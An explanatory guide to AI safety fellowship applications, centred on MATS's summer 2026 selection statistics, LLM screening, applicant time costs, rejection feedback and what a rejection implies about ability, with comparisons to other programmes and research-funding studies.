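MATS has published unusually detailed figures for summer 2026, the first time it reviewed applications centrally. Before that, each stream reviewed its own applicants. A stream is one mentor, or a small group of mentors, choosing their own fellows. These are MATS's counts:

| Point reached | People | Share of applicants | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
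| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% | Screening by an LLM |
| Reached stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% | Mostly scores from an LLM |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | Streams |
| Made a stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | Streams |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% | Position on those lists |

The other 63 people on the ranked lists went on the waiting list.

In stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks, such as empirical work or theory. An LLM then rejected the one in ten who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

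In stage 2, an LLM scored the remaining applications against written criteria. The empirical track, by far the largest, used this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical mark was for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics, so mathematics was only 7% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants had otherwise the same marks, but one had done alignment research and the other had studied fluid dynamics, the second would score 20% lower. A learner's own alignment experiment might reduce that penalty, though it is unclear how much credit the LLM gave for unsupervised work.

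Stage 2 removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage. Two-thirds of the 2,077 applicants who got no offer were rejected in stage 1 or 2, largely on an LLM's reading of their materials, so their rejections don't reflect any researcher's opinion of their ideas.

MATS let some people into stage 3 by routes other than the main score. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 applicants got through because their coding test scores were in the top 10%, and streams ranked five of them. Streams ranked none of the 14 people who had only just got through on the main score. Both groups are tiny, but a very good coding test apparently helped some people whose CVs hadn't impressed the LLM.

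In stage 3, applicants chose streams and answered their questions. Many empirical streams also tested research taste by asking applicants to assess a made-up research direction involving nanobots. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, streams ranked 47% of the people whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. Of the 393 people who took the test, MATS flagged 24 for misusing AI tools. Their average score was as high as the top group's, but streams ranked only three of them. According to its *Summer 2026* page, MATS bans applicants from using LLMs to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it. MATS uses LLMs for much of its own grading.

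Selection criteria also differ between streams. MATS (2026) found that interpretability streams weighted mathematics and research skills heavily, while streams on overseeing and controlling AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. One mentor working on the theory of agents describes fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. Another mentor has chosen people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole programme without producing anything obvious. An experiment like Jo's could be a good sample for an interpretability stream but nearly irrelevant to either of these mentors.

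Every MATS applicant names two referees, and MATS sends a form to the referees of applicants who get far enough in the process. In *10.0 process & design questions*, MATS reports that a reference from an AI safety organisation was the type most strongly associated with being ranked, though some of the association probably reflects the experience that led to the reference. Unaffiliated learners might get one from a mentor in a part-time programme such as EleutherAI's SOAR.

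### Acceptance rates and the current process

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. In summer 2026 it made offers to 5.7%, which suggests that getting in has become slightly easier since 2025, though that figure is for offers rather than acceptances.

These rates depend on whom MATS counts as an applicant. In summer 2025, the rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage. In summer 2026, 16% of those who reached stage 3 got an offer. The rate also varied between tracks, from 6.4% for people who chose empirical work to 2.2% for those who chose computing infrastructure. These groups overlap because many people chose several tracks.

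MATS opens applications for its summer 2027 programme on 17 December 2026, and the programme runs from 1 June to 20 August. It now has seven tracks, including biosecurity and founding organisations. If MATS keeps the process it used for winter 2027, applicants will start with two long answers of 200 to 600 words each, a 20-minute reasoning test and perhaps a few questions for each track. Those who advance in the empirical track then take one or two tests of research taste and technical skill before they can apply to streams. Applicants to other tracks skip these tests. Mentors then read the applications, and often hold interviews or set work tests. MATS matches people using both the mentors' rankings and the applicants'.

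According to *Applying to MATS*, applications for summer 2026 were open from 16 December to 18 January, and successful applicants heard by early April. Someone who applied on the first day could therefore have waited more than three months for a final decision. That is long enough to finish another experiment, so it makes little sense to pause a project while waiting.

### Hours spent by two applicants

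Two people who applied to MATS in different rounds have published diaries of the process. One didn't get an offer, and the other got into a stream run by OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026.

| Part of the application | Applicant without an offer | Applicant with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| General application | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Questions from streams | 13 hours | 20–25 hours |
| Standard tests | 2 hours | 4 hours |
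| Work test or interview preparation | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Total | 22 hours | 35–40 hours |

The applicant who got no offer scored 600 out of 600 on the coding test. The successful applicant scored 435 out of 600 on a different one and thought this was near the bottom. Two cases are too few to tell how much the tests matter, but a learner who does badly on one still has reason to keep going.

The successful applicant spent most of their application time on questions from streams. They wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams, eight of which rejected them. They now recommend applying to three to five and think a similar applicant could complete the whole application in about 24 hours. MATS's own figures fit this advice. People who applied to more streams did better, but they already had higher scores, and once MATS accounted for those scores, the extra applications made little difference.

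Most applicants spend far less time than either diarist because they leave before the stream questions. In summer 2026, 64% never reached them.

A full application is an inefficient way to get a critique. In the same 22 hours, a learner could write a plan and send it to more than thirty researchers, if they could find that many suitable ones. Neither diarist mentions getting any written comments on a proposal. But an application does give the learner a chance at much more feedback. A place includes at least twelve hours of meetings with a mentor, so a 5.7% chance of one works out to about 40 minutes of a mentor's time on average. For someone who has reached stage 3, with a 16% chance, the average is nearly two hours. A place also includes a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 of computing power.

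Interviews were the closest thing to feedback that either diarist described. Both interviewers brought up a research idea from the application, and neither applicant was prepared. One hadn't thought about the proposal in a while, and the other had spent a lot of time reading the interviewer's papers, which never came up. It may help applicants to reread their proposal before an interview and write down the researcher's questions about it straight afterwards. If a researcher spends five minutes asking how the applicant would rule out a less interesting explanation, the proposal probably didn't make that clear.

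Applicants may be rejected even after a good interview. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews that seemed to go reasonably well but ended in rejection because each mentor could take only a handful of people.

### Neel Nanda's research task

Nanda runs a separate admissions process for his MATS stream, based mainly on a piece of research. For the round due in August 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could read as much as they liked beforehand and take up to two extra hours to write a summary. Nanda wanted to learn something new, and he looked for a clear hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and an honest explanation of the findings. Unlike MATS's general application, his task allowed LLMs. He strongly recommended using them but rejected careless machine-written documents.

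The best 32 or so applicants enter a five-week online phase, and in the August 2025 round about eight of them were to continue to a 12-week in-person programme. For summer 2026, the work was due on 23 December 2025 and decisions came around 12 January, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). That three-week wait is short for a fellowship. Nanda's deadline fell before MATS's general one, so anyone interested in summer 2027 may want to check his dates now.

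Nanda says he tried to design the task to be worth the time whatever the outcome, and that he has heard from unsuccessful applicants who enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue research. But people who felt they had wasted a weekend are less likely to have told him. He also reports that the median participant in the online phase thought it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Those participants had all been accepted, so their ratings don't show whether the task was worth doing for applicants who were rejected.

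Even so, his claim is more believable than it would be for most applications, because an unsuccessful applicant still has a small research project, which is much easier to reuse than an essay about wanting to join MATS. Finishing the project also tests whether they like the work. In a comment on *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda says many people who are completely new to the subject spend a weekend on a small project for his application.

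Applicants can then show the project to other readers. One learner published some unsuccessful projects, including their submission to Nanda. A stranger read through them, mentioned some related research and offered to introduce the learner to people who might help. The learner hadn't expected anyone to read the projects in such depth, but the stranger said they had only looked through them quickly, and most of the comments were about presentation and working with other people.

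Nanda's call for applications doesn't appear to promise comments to people he turns down, but he has published successful past submissions and a description of what he looks for, which partly make up for this. A learner could list the three worst weaknesses of their own write-up, read two of the successful submissions, and see whether the list changes. This can help them calibrate their judgment of their own work, though it won't reveal a bug.

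The task is less useful to people who don't want to do interpretability, and Nanda advises against applying if it doesn't sound fun. Jo could submit the existing honesty experiment, but Nanda holds earlier work to a higher standard. Jo would probably do better to spend up to 20 hours on a new question, such as what makes the steered answers shorter.

MATS has some evidence that Nanda's task identifies different people from its own screening. In summer 2026, 23 of his trainees were also in the general process, and 14 of them didn't pass stage 2. Streams ranked eight of those 14 (57%) and five of the nine who did pass (56%). Nanda may have done some of the ranking himself, which weakens the case for judging people by their research. MATS concludes that it was correct to score the 14 below its cut-off, and that Nanda may be looking for something the score doesn't measure.

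### Other programmes

Fellowships are easiest to compare on pay and length. Many don't seem to publish acceptance rates, so applicants share numbers they have heard. Most of the hour counts below come from the diary of the applicant who had no MATS offer and applied to seven programmes.

| Programme | Share accepted | Time to apply | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 13% to 33% in autumn 2025, depending on how many projects people applied to | 9 hours for five projects | Part-time, online and unpaid |
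| ERA | About 1%, but only by hearsay | 3.5 hours | 10 weeks in Cambridge, £10,000 |
| Astra | No published figure | 17.5 hours | Five months in Berkeley, about $8,000 a month |
| Anthropic Fellows | No published figure | No published figure | Four months, $3,850 a week |
| AI Safety Camp | No published figure | No published figure | Online and unpaid |
| BlueDot's technical course | No published figure | No published figure | 30 hours, free |

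SPAR is probably the most accessible of the programmes that offer a research mentor. Its projects take 5 to 20 hours a week, and many successful applicants have had no research experience, according to *SPAR Spring 2026*. In autumn 2025, the number of applicants per project ranged from five to 249.

In *Advice for applying*, SPAR encourages people to apply to lots of projects. It accepted 13% of those who applied to one or two, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Extra applications probably do help at SPAR, as long as the learner has time to answer the questions properly. The keenest applicants might simply be the strongest, as at MATS, but then one wouldn't expect them to do worse with each application. If each decision were independent, the acceptance rates would imply about a 9% chance per application in the first group and 5% in the last.

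ERA's first form takes about two hours, and ERA interviews roughly the top 20% of applicants, according to *About the Fellowship*. The diarist believed that about 3% reached the final round and 1% got an offer. ERA planned to accept 30 to 35 people for winter 2027, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If 1% of applicants got offers in that round, at least 3,000 people would have applied, many more than applied to MATS in summer 2026. The rumour may be true of some earlier round, but the 20% figure is safer to rely on. The diarist had also heard that MATS accepted 8% in their round, which is higher than either of the recent rates MATS has given.

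ERA's interviews were the diarist's favourite part of any application. In the first, applicants had 30 seconds to think about a prompt and five minutes to record an answer. The second was an hour with a researcher, whose difficult questions made the diarist think harder about their own views. Reaching the second interview took only 3.5 hours of work in total, but most applicants don't get that far.

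Applying to Astra, which Constellation runs, took the diarist five times as long. The research assessment alone lasted five hours and required applicants to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Astra shares coding scores and references with MATS, which saves some time for people applying to both. Astra doesn't always keep applicants informed. In a comment under *Astra Fellowship*, someone who had taken the coding test asked whether anyone had heard back yet.

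The Anthropic Fellows programme checks references, then holds technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic reports that over 80% of an earlier cohort produced papers. Applicants don't need a PhD or previous publications, but this doesn't indicate their chances of getting in.

The diarist spent about 63 hours on the seven applications and got offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra. Most programmes asked similar questions, so reusing answers saved a lot of work. But timing limits how many programmes a learner can combine. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, notes that most run once or twice a year with short application windows, and recommends filling in their expression-of-interest forms between rounds.

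Fellowship project listings can help learners judge a research question even if they never apply. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications, which involved reading many project descriptions. Garg then collected the projects offered by MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal fellowship, and treated each as its mentor's bet on what is worth studying. If five mentors are offering projects close to a learner's question, that is decent evidence that people in the field care about it. If nobody is, the question may be neglected or a dead end, and the learner will have to ask someone which it is.

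### A collection of rejection letters

In 2026, someone who had received several rejections gathered letters that they and their colleagues had got from more than 20 organisations, and used Claude to look for common features. They divided rejected applicants into four groups:

- near misses, who would have been a good fit but came just below the line because there weren't enough places
- people who need more skills or background first
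- long shots, who might not be a good fit even with more training
- people in the wrong stream, such as someone suited to governance who applied to a technical programme, or someone overqualified.

People who can't take part because of a visa, their location or money don't fit any of these groups.

Many organisations send all four groups the same rejection letter. Almost all the letters encouraged people to reapply, nearly half recommended BlueDot, and many suggested 80,000 Hours or publishing some work. Reapplying is sensible for someone who was nearly accepted, but may waste another year for someone who applied to the wrong stream. The BlueDot recommendation is frustrating for someone who has already finished its courses. A few organisations sent only a couple of sentences, with no suggestions.

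A few did much more. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, had seven versions of its letter, including one that invited overqualified people to apply as teachers. Lateral Workshop told its top applicants that they had come close. Constellation explained what it looks for and what had made past applicants stand out. MARS, a part-time research programme, sent more information roughly a month later. Horizon, which helps people move into policy careers, invited its best unsuccessful applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

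Most of these letters still give only a verdict. "You were a near miss" is much more useful than "no" because it helps a learner decide whether to reapply or change course, but it doesn't identify a flaw in their work. The one clear case of a critique came from MATS, which sent someone who reached its third stage long, personal feedback on their work test, with resources chosen for their project. An LLM wrote much of that feedback, so it needs the same caution as any other AI review, although MATS could at least compare the test with other applicants' tests.

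The collection has limits. It came from one person's acquaintances, and the collector praised the letters for how much help they offered. Nobody has followed the recipients to see whether those with longer letters did better work or were even more likely to reapply.

### Whether organisers should send more feedback

The collector mainly argues that people who get a bare rejection may leave the field, including some who nearly got in. Fellowships have already done most of the work of finding these people. A commenter with experience of large recruitment rounds added that feedback becomes more valuable at later stages, when applicants have put more into applying. Someone who has spent 35 hours has a better claim to an explanation than someone who spent two hours on a form.

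Organisers have three main reasons not to give rejected applicants feedback. Running a selection process already leaves them short of time. In some countries, feedback creates a legal risk, because a rejected applicant could use a careless sentence as evidence of unlawful discrimination. And advice can be wrong for the person who receives it, especially if the organiser has only seen a CV tailored to the programme.

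Time is a real constraint, but how much is needed depends on who gets feedback. At ten minutes each, writing to all 2,077 people who didn't get an offer from MATS in summer 2026 would take 346 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. Writing to the 63 people on the waiting list would take ten and a half hours. Streams had given work tests or interviews to 393 people who got no offer, and ten minutes for each of them would come to about 40 minutes per mentor. These mentors had looked at the work, so they would mostly be writing down opinions they had already formed.

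The legal risk is harder to assess. It gives organisers a reason to avoid improvised remarks about a person, but a weaker reason to avoid specific comments on a work test, such as "the proposed experiment had no control". The risk of misdirected advice is mostly a reason to avoid career recommendations, because an organiser can notice a missing control without knowing the applicant's history.

Describing what strong and weak candidates did takes less effort. The same commenter had seen this work well in large recruitment rounds, with feedback that, for example, strong candidates identified particular risks and explained their consequences, while weaker ones missed most of the risks or never connected them to consequences. An organiser can write one description per test and send it to everybody, but this makes the next test easier to game, so they may have to change the questions each time.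 Applicants can compare the description with their own answers if they kept a copy, which is a good reason to save every answer before submitting it.

Learners can also ask an organiser for feedback, ideally with a narrow question that the organiser can answer in a few words, such as "Was I close, or would I need different experience first?" The person who wrote Constellation's rejection letter used a public comment to invite suggestions for improving it, so at least one organiser is interested in what applicants want to know.

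Asking is especially worthwhile if a decision contradicts what a mentor said, because programmes make administrative mistakes. Every SPAR project initially rejected the diarist who applied to seven programmes. Two mentors who had interviewed the diarist then got in touch, surprised by the rejections. There had been a misunderstanding about how the selection worked, and SPAR accepted the diarist after they contacted the organisers.

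## How much a rejection says about the applicant

SPAR's rejections of the diarist were a mistake, but most rejections are deliberate, and applicants have to decide what to conclude from them. They may give up work they would have been good at if they read too much into one, or spend years on work that doesn't suit them if they ignore them all. How much a rejection should change an applicant's opinion of their own ability depends on how well selectors can tell strong applicants from weak ones, and on how many strong applicants they turn away anyway.

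The best evidence is a set of 31 analyses of MATS selection data, dated 10 May 2026. They are unsigned, but the writer had MATS's internal records and makes recommendations about its next round in the first person, so was probably on the staff. The method notes cite a file called CLAUDE.md, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding tool, so an AI model probably did much of the work. The tables are more reliable than the summaries around them, several of which don't match the numbers.

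### Predicting which applicants streams want

The analyses use AUC (area under the curve) for yes-or-no outcomes. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every ranked applicant scored higher than every unranked one.

The main score is the composite, the weighted mark that an LLM gave applicants in stage 2. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite predicted which applicants streams ranked with an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 people who chose the empirical track. That figure overstates how well the composite predicts rankings, because the composite itself largely determined who reached stage 3, and streams ranked only people who reached it. Among the 791 who did, the AUC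 was 0.68, so in about a third of pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the composite would put the two in the wrong order.

The test of research taste did about as well as the composite, with an AUC of 0.63 compared with 0.62 among the 393 people who took the test. MATS found almost no correlation between the two (0.03), so a poor result on one barely predicts a poor result on the other. Streams that asked for the test presumably looked at the results, so its AUC partly measures how much they relied on it.

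Streams also disagreed with the composite score about the applicants they liked best. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's preference ranking with the ranking by composite score. Across 25 streams, the correlation ran from −0.60 to 0.88, with a median of 0.20. Most of these streams ranked fewer than a dozen people, so chance accounts for much of that range.

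MATS recommends that future rounds cut the lowest-scoring 30% or 40% of stage 3 applicants, saying that streams almost never rank them. But the table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest tenth. A 40% cut would have removed 33 of the 130 ranked people in the table, or about a quarter. Some of those 33 probably reached stage 3 by routes that didn't depend on the score, but streams still wanted them.

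### Predicting how fellows perform

Streams' choices are still only choices. To find out whether applications predict good work, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares them with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. It uses R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of measurements accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the average)

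An R² of 0 means the measurements predict ratings no better than giving everyone the average rating, and 1 means they predict every rating exactly. The measurements included education, a coding test and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for things like publications and research independence. The table adds results for the coding test alone from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* It covers the three cohorts before summer 2026.

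| Cohort | All features against mentors' ratings (R²) | Coding test against admission (AUC) | Coding test against mentors' ratings (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 0.08 | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| 8th | 0.34 | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| 9th | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

MATS's summary gives an R² of under 25% for every cohort, but two of the three figures are higher. The average of all three is 23%, which may be where the claim came from. If the data follow a bell curve, someone using these features to guess which of two fellows got the better rating would be right 59%, 70% and 67% of the time in the three cohorts.

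Even these figures are partly due to chance, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows and any set of features will fit a small group somewhat by accident. Seven random numbers per person would give an R² of about 0.13 in the 9th cohort. The usual correction for this lowers the three results to about 0.03, 0.26 and 0.15.

Another distortion, which statisticians call range restriction, has the opposite effect. Mentors rated only people who got in, and those people resemble one another more than the applicants did. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017), a paper on physics students, points out that someone who enters a doctoral programme despite a low test score probably has another strength that made up for it.

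An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that coding skill and research judgement each come in levels 1, 2 and 3, all nine combinations are equally common, and a fellow's performance is the sum of the two. Across all applicants, coding skill accounts for half the variation in performance. Suppose the programme then admits only people with a total of 5 or 6. Three combinations remain (2 + 3, 3 + 2 and 3 + 3), and among them coding skill accounts for a quarter of the variation. Coding skill still adds as much to performance as before, but the weaker coders who were admitted all have level 3 judgement, which partly offsets their weaker coding.

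There is a rough correction for this too. If a measurement is k times as spread out among all applicants as among those admitted, then

R² among all applicants = k² × R² ÷ (1 + (k² − 1) × R²)

where the R² on the right is the one among people admitted. With k = 2, an R² of 0.15 among fellows would become 0.41 among applicants. MATS hasn't published k for these cohorts, but 2 isn't outlandish. For one part of the graduate admissions test in American physics, *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021) reports that scores cover more than twice the range among interested test-takers that they cover among enrolled students.

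MATS found that the coding test predicted admission but not performance. It calls this a paradox and recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. But selectors considered the test in those cohorts, so weak coders needed other strengths to get in. If selectors give a skill more weight than the work deserves, it can even correlate negatively with performance among the people they admit, although it helps everyone who has it. MATS may be right to rely on the test less, but these results don't show that coding practice is a waste of a learner's time.

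Mentors' ratings of fellows are unreliable, so no application could predict them closely. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, from research execution to alignment with the programme's mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation. A mentor who likes a fellow tends to rate them higher on everything. In MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses*, mentors' ratings correlated only weakly with other reviews of the same fellows (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06).

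The one outside check comes from summer 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran a joint stream and set their own five-hour engineering test for applicants. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite score and the result among the 87 people who finished the test, with a plausible range of −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. Nobody has rated the work of the people MATS rejected, so the predictive power of its applications is unknown. It is probably stronger than the figures for admitted fellows suggest, but still far too weak to settle what one person can do.

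### Bayes' rule and one rejection

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a rejection should make:

chance of being strong after a rejection = chance of being strong before × (share of strong applicants rejected ÷ share of all applicants rejected)

Suppose an applicant counts as strong if their composite score is in the top fifth, a group of 338 among the 1,683 empirical applicants in MATS's table. Streams ranked 147 applicants, including 97 strong ones, so 71.3% of strong applicants and 91.3% of all applicants went unranked. Before learning the result, an applicant has a 20.1% chance of being strong. Going unranked lowers that chance to 15.7% (241 of 1,536), while being ranked raises it to 66% (97 of 147).

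Good news therefore moves the estimate by 46 percentage points and bad news by about four. The NeurIPS experiments showed the same lopsidedness.

This example illustrates the logic but doesn't measure talent. The top fifth here are the people whose materials an LLM scored highest. Because that score controlled who got through to the streams, high scorers would have done better than low scorers even if the score had nothing to do with talent.

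The formula implies that a rejection from any programme can't reduce the estimate by a larger proportion than the share of strong applicants who get in. Streams ranked 29% of the top fifth, so going unranked could lower the estimate by at most 29%, and it lowered it by 22%. Rejection from an easy programme therefore lowers the estimate more than rejection from a hard one. If an introductory course accepts 90% of strong applicants and 40% of the rest, a rejection cuts a 20% chance of being strong to 4%.

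### The stage of rejection

Most applicants know more than the final answer, because they know how far they got. MATS's figures give very different results for different stages:

| What the applicant knows | Chance of being in the top fifth by score |
|---|---|
| Has just applied | 338 of 1,683 (20%) |
| Stopped before stage 3 | 1 of 892 (0.1%) |
| Reached stage 3, no decision yet | 337 of 791 (43%) |
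| Reached stage 3, unranked | 240 of 644 (37%) |
| Got a work test or interview, unranked | 124 of 257 (48%) |
| On a stream's ranked list | 97 of 147 (66%) |

The 0.1% is almost true by definition, because most of these rejections were based on the score. It should make applicants worry more about their CV than their research. Someone who reaches stage 3 and goes unranked ends up with a higher estimate than when they applied, because reaching stage 3 raised the estimate and the rejection lowered it only a little. On these numbers, a person who got as far as a work test or an interview should feel encouraged. Few do, I suspect because the last message they received was a rejection.

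A refusal from a single stream is even weaker evidence. Applicants at stage 3 applied to between eight and nine streams on average, and streams ranked the applicant in only 257 of 9,143 cases, or 2.8%, according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* One stream ranked 5 of its 396 applicants, while another ranked 13 of 60. By the rule above, a refusal from the first could matter only if that stream reliably picked out strong people, and it couldn't have picked many of them because it ranked only five applicants.

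### Five rejections on one CV

Suppose someone gets five rejections, each as informative as going unranked in the example above. Streams passed over 71.3% of the top fifth and 96.3% of everybody else, so each rejection multiplies the odds of being in the top fifth by 0.74 (71.3 ÷ 96.3). The odds start at about 0.25, or one to four. If the five decisions were independent, the odds would fall to 0.25 × 0.74⁵ = 0.056, a chance of about 5%.

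The rejections are rarely independent. If all five programmes reacted to the same gap in the same CV, the last four rejections add no information, and the chance stays at 16%. Real cases fall between 5% and 16%. The chance is nearer 16% if the applicant sent all five applications in one month with the same CV and reused answers, particularly if some of the programmes share test scores and references, as MATS and Astra do. It is nearer 5% if the rejections were spread over two years and each application was based on a different piece of research.

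An applicant with several rejections can learn more by changing the evidence in their application than by sending the same evidence to another programme. They might run a new experiment, find a new referee, or apply to a programme that, like Neel Nanda's, judges applicants on a research task first.

### Repeat applicants

About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that reapplying improves an applicant's chances.

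MATS offers three explanations. People who nearly got in, or who have improved since, may be more likely to reapply. Repeat applicants may have thought more about AI safety by their second attempt, or they may just know how to fill in the form. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, and didn't link the answer to the earlier round or its result, so it can't tell these explanations apart.

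Among empirical applicants at stage 3, streams ranked 25.9% of repeat applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, a gap of 11 percentage points, compared with 9 in the whole pool. These figures don't support the summary's other claims, that most of the gap comes from the early stages and that streams didn't treat the two groups very differently. The two groups had nearly the same average composite score by then (2.51 and 2.44), so streams apparently saw something in repeat applicants that the score didn't capture. Better answers to the streams' questions or another year of research might explain this, but familiarity with the first form can't explain much of it.

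Applicants for British medical research funding show a similar pattern. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied people who applied for early-career awards from the Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. At the last stage, people who had applied before had 1.87 times the odds of success of first-time applicants, after adjusting for age, publications, earlier funding and several other differences. The same doubt applies, because people choose whether to reapply.

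An applicant who reached an interview and has since finished another project can reasonably expect better odds than a first-time applicant. The 15.2% figure isn't a reliable estimate for someone who was rejected at stage 1 and plans to send the same CV.

### Noise in judgements of newcomers

Alignment researcher Lawrence Chan wrote *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) for people who give up after one bad signal. He describes people who left the field after MATS or a similar programme rejected them, and says far too many others were afraid to apply for anything after one bad conversation with a senior researcher.

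Chan first argues that selectors see very little of each applicant. UC Berkeley expects first-round reviewers for its AI doctorate to spend about ten minutes on each application. Even a work test covers only a few hours of someone's work. Research taste and persistence hardly show up on a CV, and applicants can get lucky by having practised a similar coding problem or chosen a project the reviewer likes. Sometimes the decision has nothing to do with the applicant. He knows of a very qualified candidate whom an organisation rejected through a clerical error and later hired for the same job.

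He thinks first impressions are worse evidence, because a short conversation favours confident people. He gives more weight to poor performance in a job, but thinks even this depends a lot on the manager, the team and the type of work. He applies the same argument to people's opinions of themselves, since they see all their own failures but mostly other people's successes.

Chan also writes that a workshop organiser told him in 2015 that he probably wasn't good enough at maths to contribute to AI safety, and that OpenAI turned him down for internships twice without an interview. Beth Barnes, who was running a project on evaluating AI models when the essay appeared, adds that she never got an interview for an internship at a big technology company, and that one AI lab discussed firing her.

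Stories of rejected applicants who later succeeded show that rejection doesn't rule out success, but not how much it lowers the chance, because nobody asks the people who were rightly rejected for their stories. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* likewise argues that the existence of astronomers who won prestigious fellowships despite low test scores doesn't prove that the test predicts badly.

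In an appendix to the essay, an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. For each, the researcher guessed how promising they had thought the person was at the time, then rated how promising the person seemed now, on a ten-point scale. The rating rose by 0.05 on average. The standard deviation of the changes, a measure of their typical size, was 1.37.

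On a ten-point scale, 1.37 looks like stability. But most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8, so the researcher was really using about four points of the scale. If the earlier and later ratings are equally spread out, the link between the two is

(standard deviation of changes)² = 2 × (standard deviation of ratings)² × (1 − correlation)

Ratings spread evenly over 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a standard deviation of 1.12. Two unrelated sets of such ratings would give changes with a standard deviation of 1.58, not much more than the actual 1.37. The implied correlation between first impression and later opinion is about 0.25. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation would be 0.58. The published figures fit anything from a weak link to a fairly strong one, so they don't show that first impressions were stable.

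The researcher reconstructed the first ratings years later, so hindsight probably makes the ratings look more consistent than they were. But some ratings changed because people really improved, not because the first impression was wrong. The researcher had also met all 60 people, so the sample probably leaves out those who seemed hopeless on paper.

The two people who ended up with the highest ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Some of that is inevitable, because the top two on a noisy list tend to be people whose ratings rose. Still, a learner whom this researcher found unimpressive in 2020 would have been wrong to take the meeting as a prediction of how well they would do later.

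Chan argues persuasively that one rejection is weak evidence about an applicant, and MATS's numbers support him. His broader advice, to be more ambitious, suits some people more than others. He wrote the essay in about four hours and warns that some readers need the opposite advice.

### What happens to near misses

Science funders have produced better evidence about near misses. They score applications and set a cutoff, and applicants just above it are very similar to those just below. Later differences between the two groups therefore come mostly from the funding decision and very little from ability.

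*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants just above and just below the funding line for an early-career grant in the Netherlands. Over the next eight years, those just below the line won half as much grant money as those just above it, according to The Scientist's *Study*. Applicants who narrowly won the grant from 2000 to 2008 were also 50% more likely to be professors by the start of 2018 than those who narrowly missed it (Bol, *Inequality in science funding*, 2018).

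The applicants who won the grant and those who missed out started out almost equal, so the grant itself made much of the difference between their later careers. That difference alone therefore doesn't show that the reviewers chose well. Part of it arose because people who missed out applied for less funding afterwards, which a rejected applicant can avoid by continuing to apply.

American data suggest that applicants who narrowly miss a grant can also catch up with those who win one. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who just missed a major grant from the National Institutes of Health with 561 who just got one. Narrowly missing the grant raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the agency's system by 12.6 percentage points. Among those who stayed, though, 16.1% of the papers that the unsuccessful applicants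 published over the next five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

The near misses did better than the winners even after Wang and colleagues adjusted for weaker scientists dropping out of the near-miss group. To make this adjustment, they removed an equal share of the winners, starting with those who had published many papers but few highly cited ones. They conclude that failure itself seems to have improved people's work.

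A larger study gives more reason for scepticism. It covered more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes, according to Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025). People who had failed the first time also had more citations when they applied again. In *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, RoRI, the institute that ran the study, attributes this mostly to selection, because unfunded people are more likely to reapply if their research has gone well. This seems a safer reading than that rejection itself improved their work.

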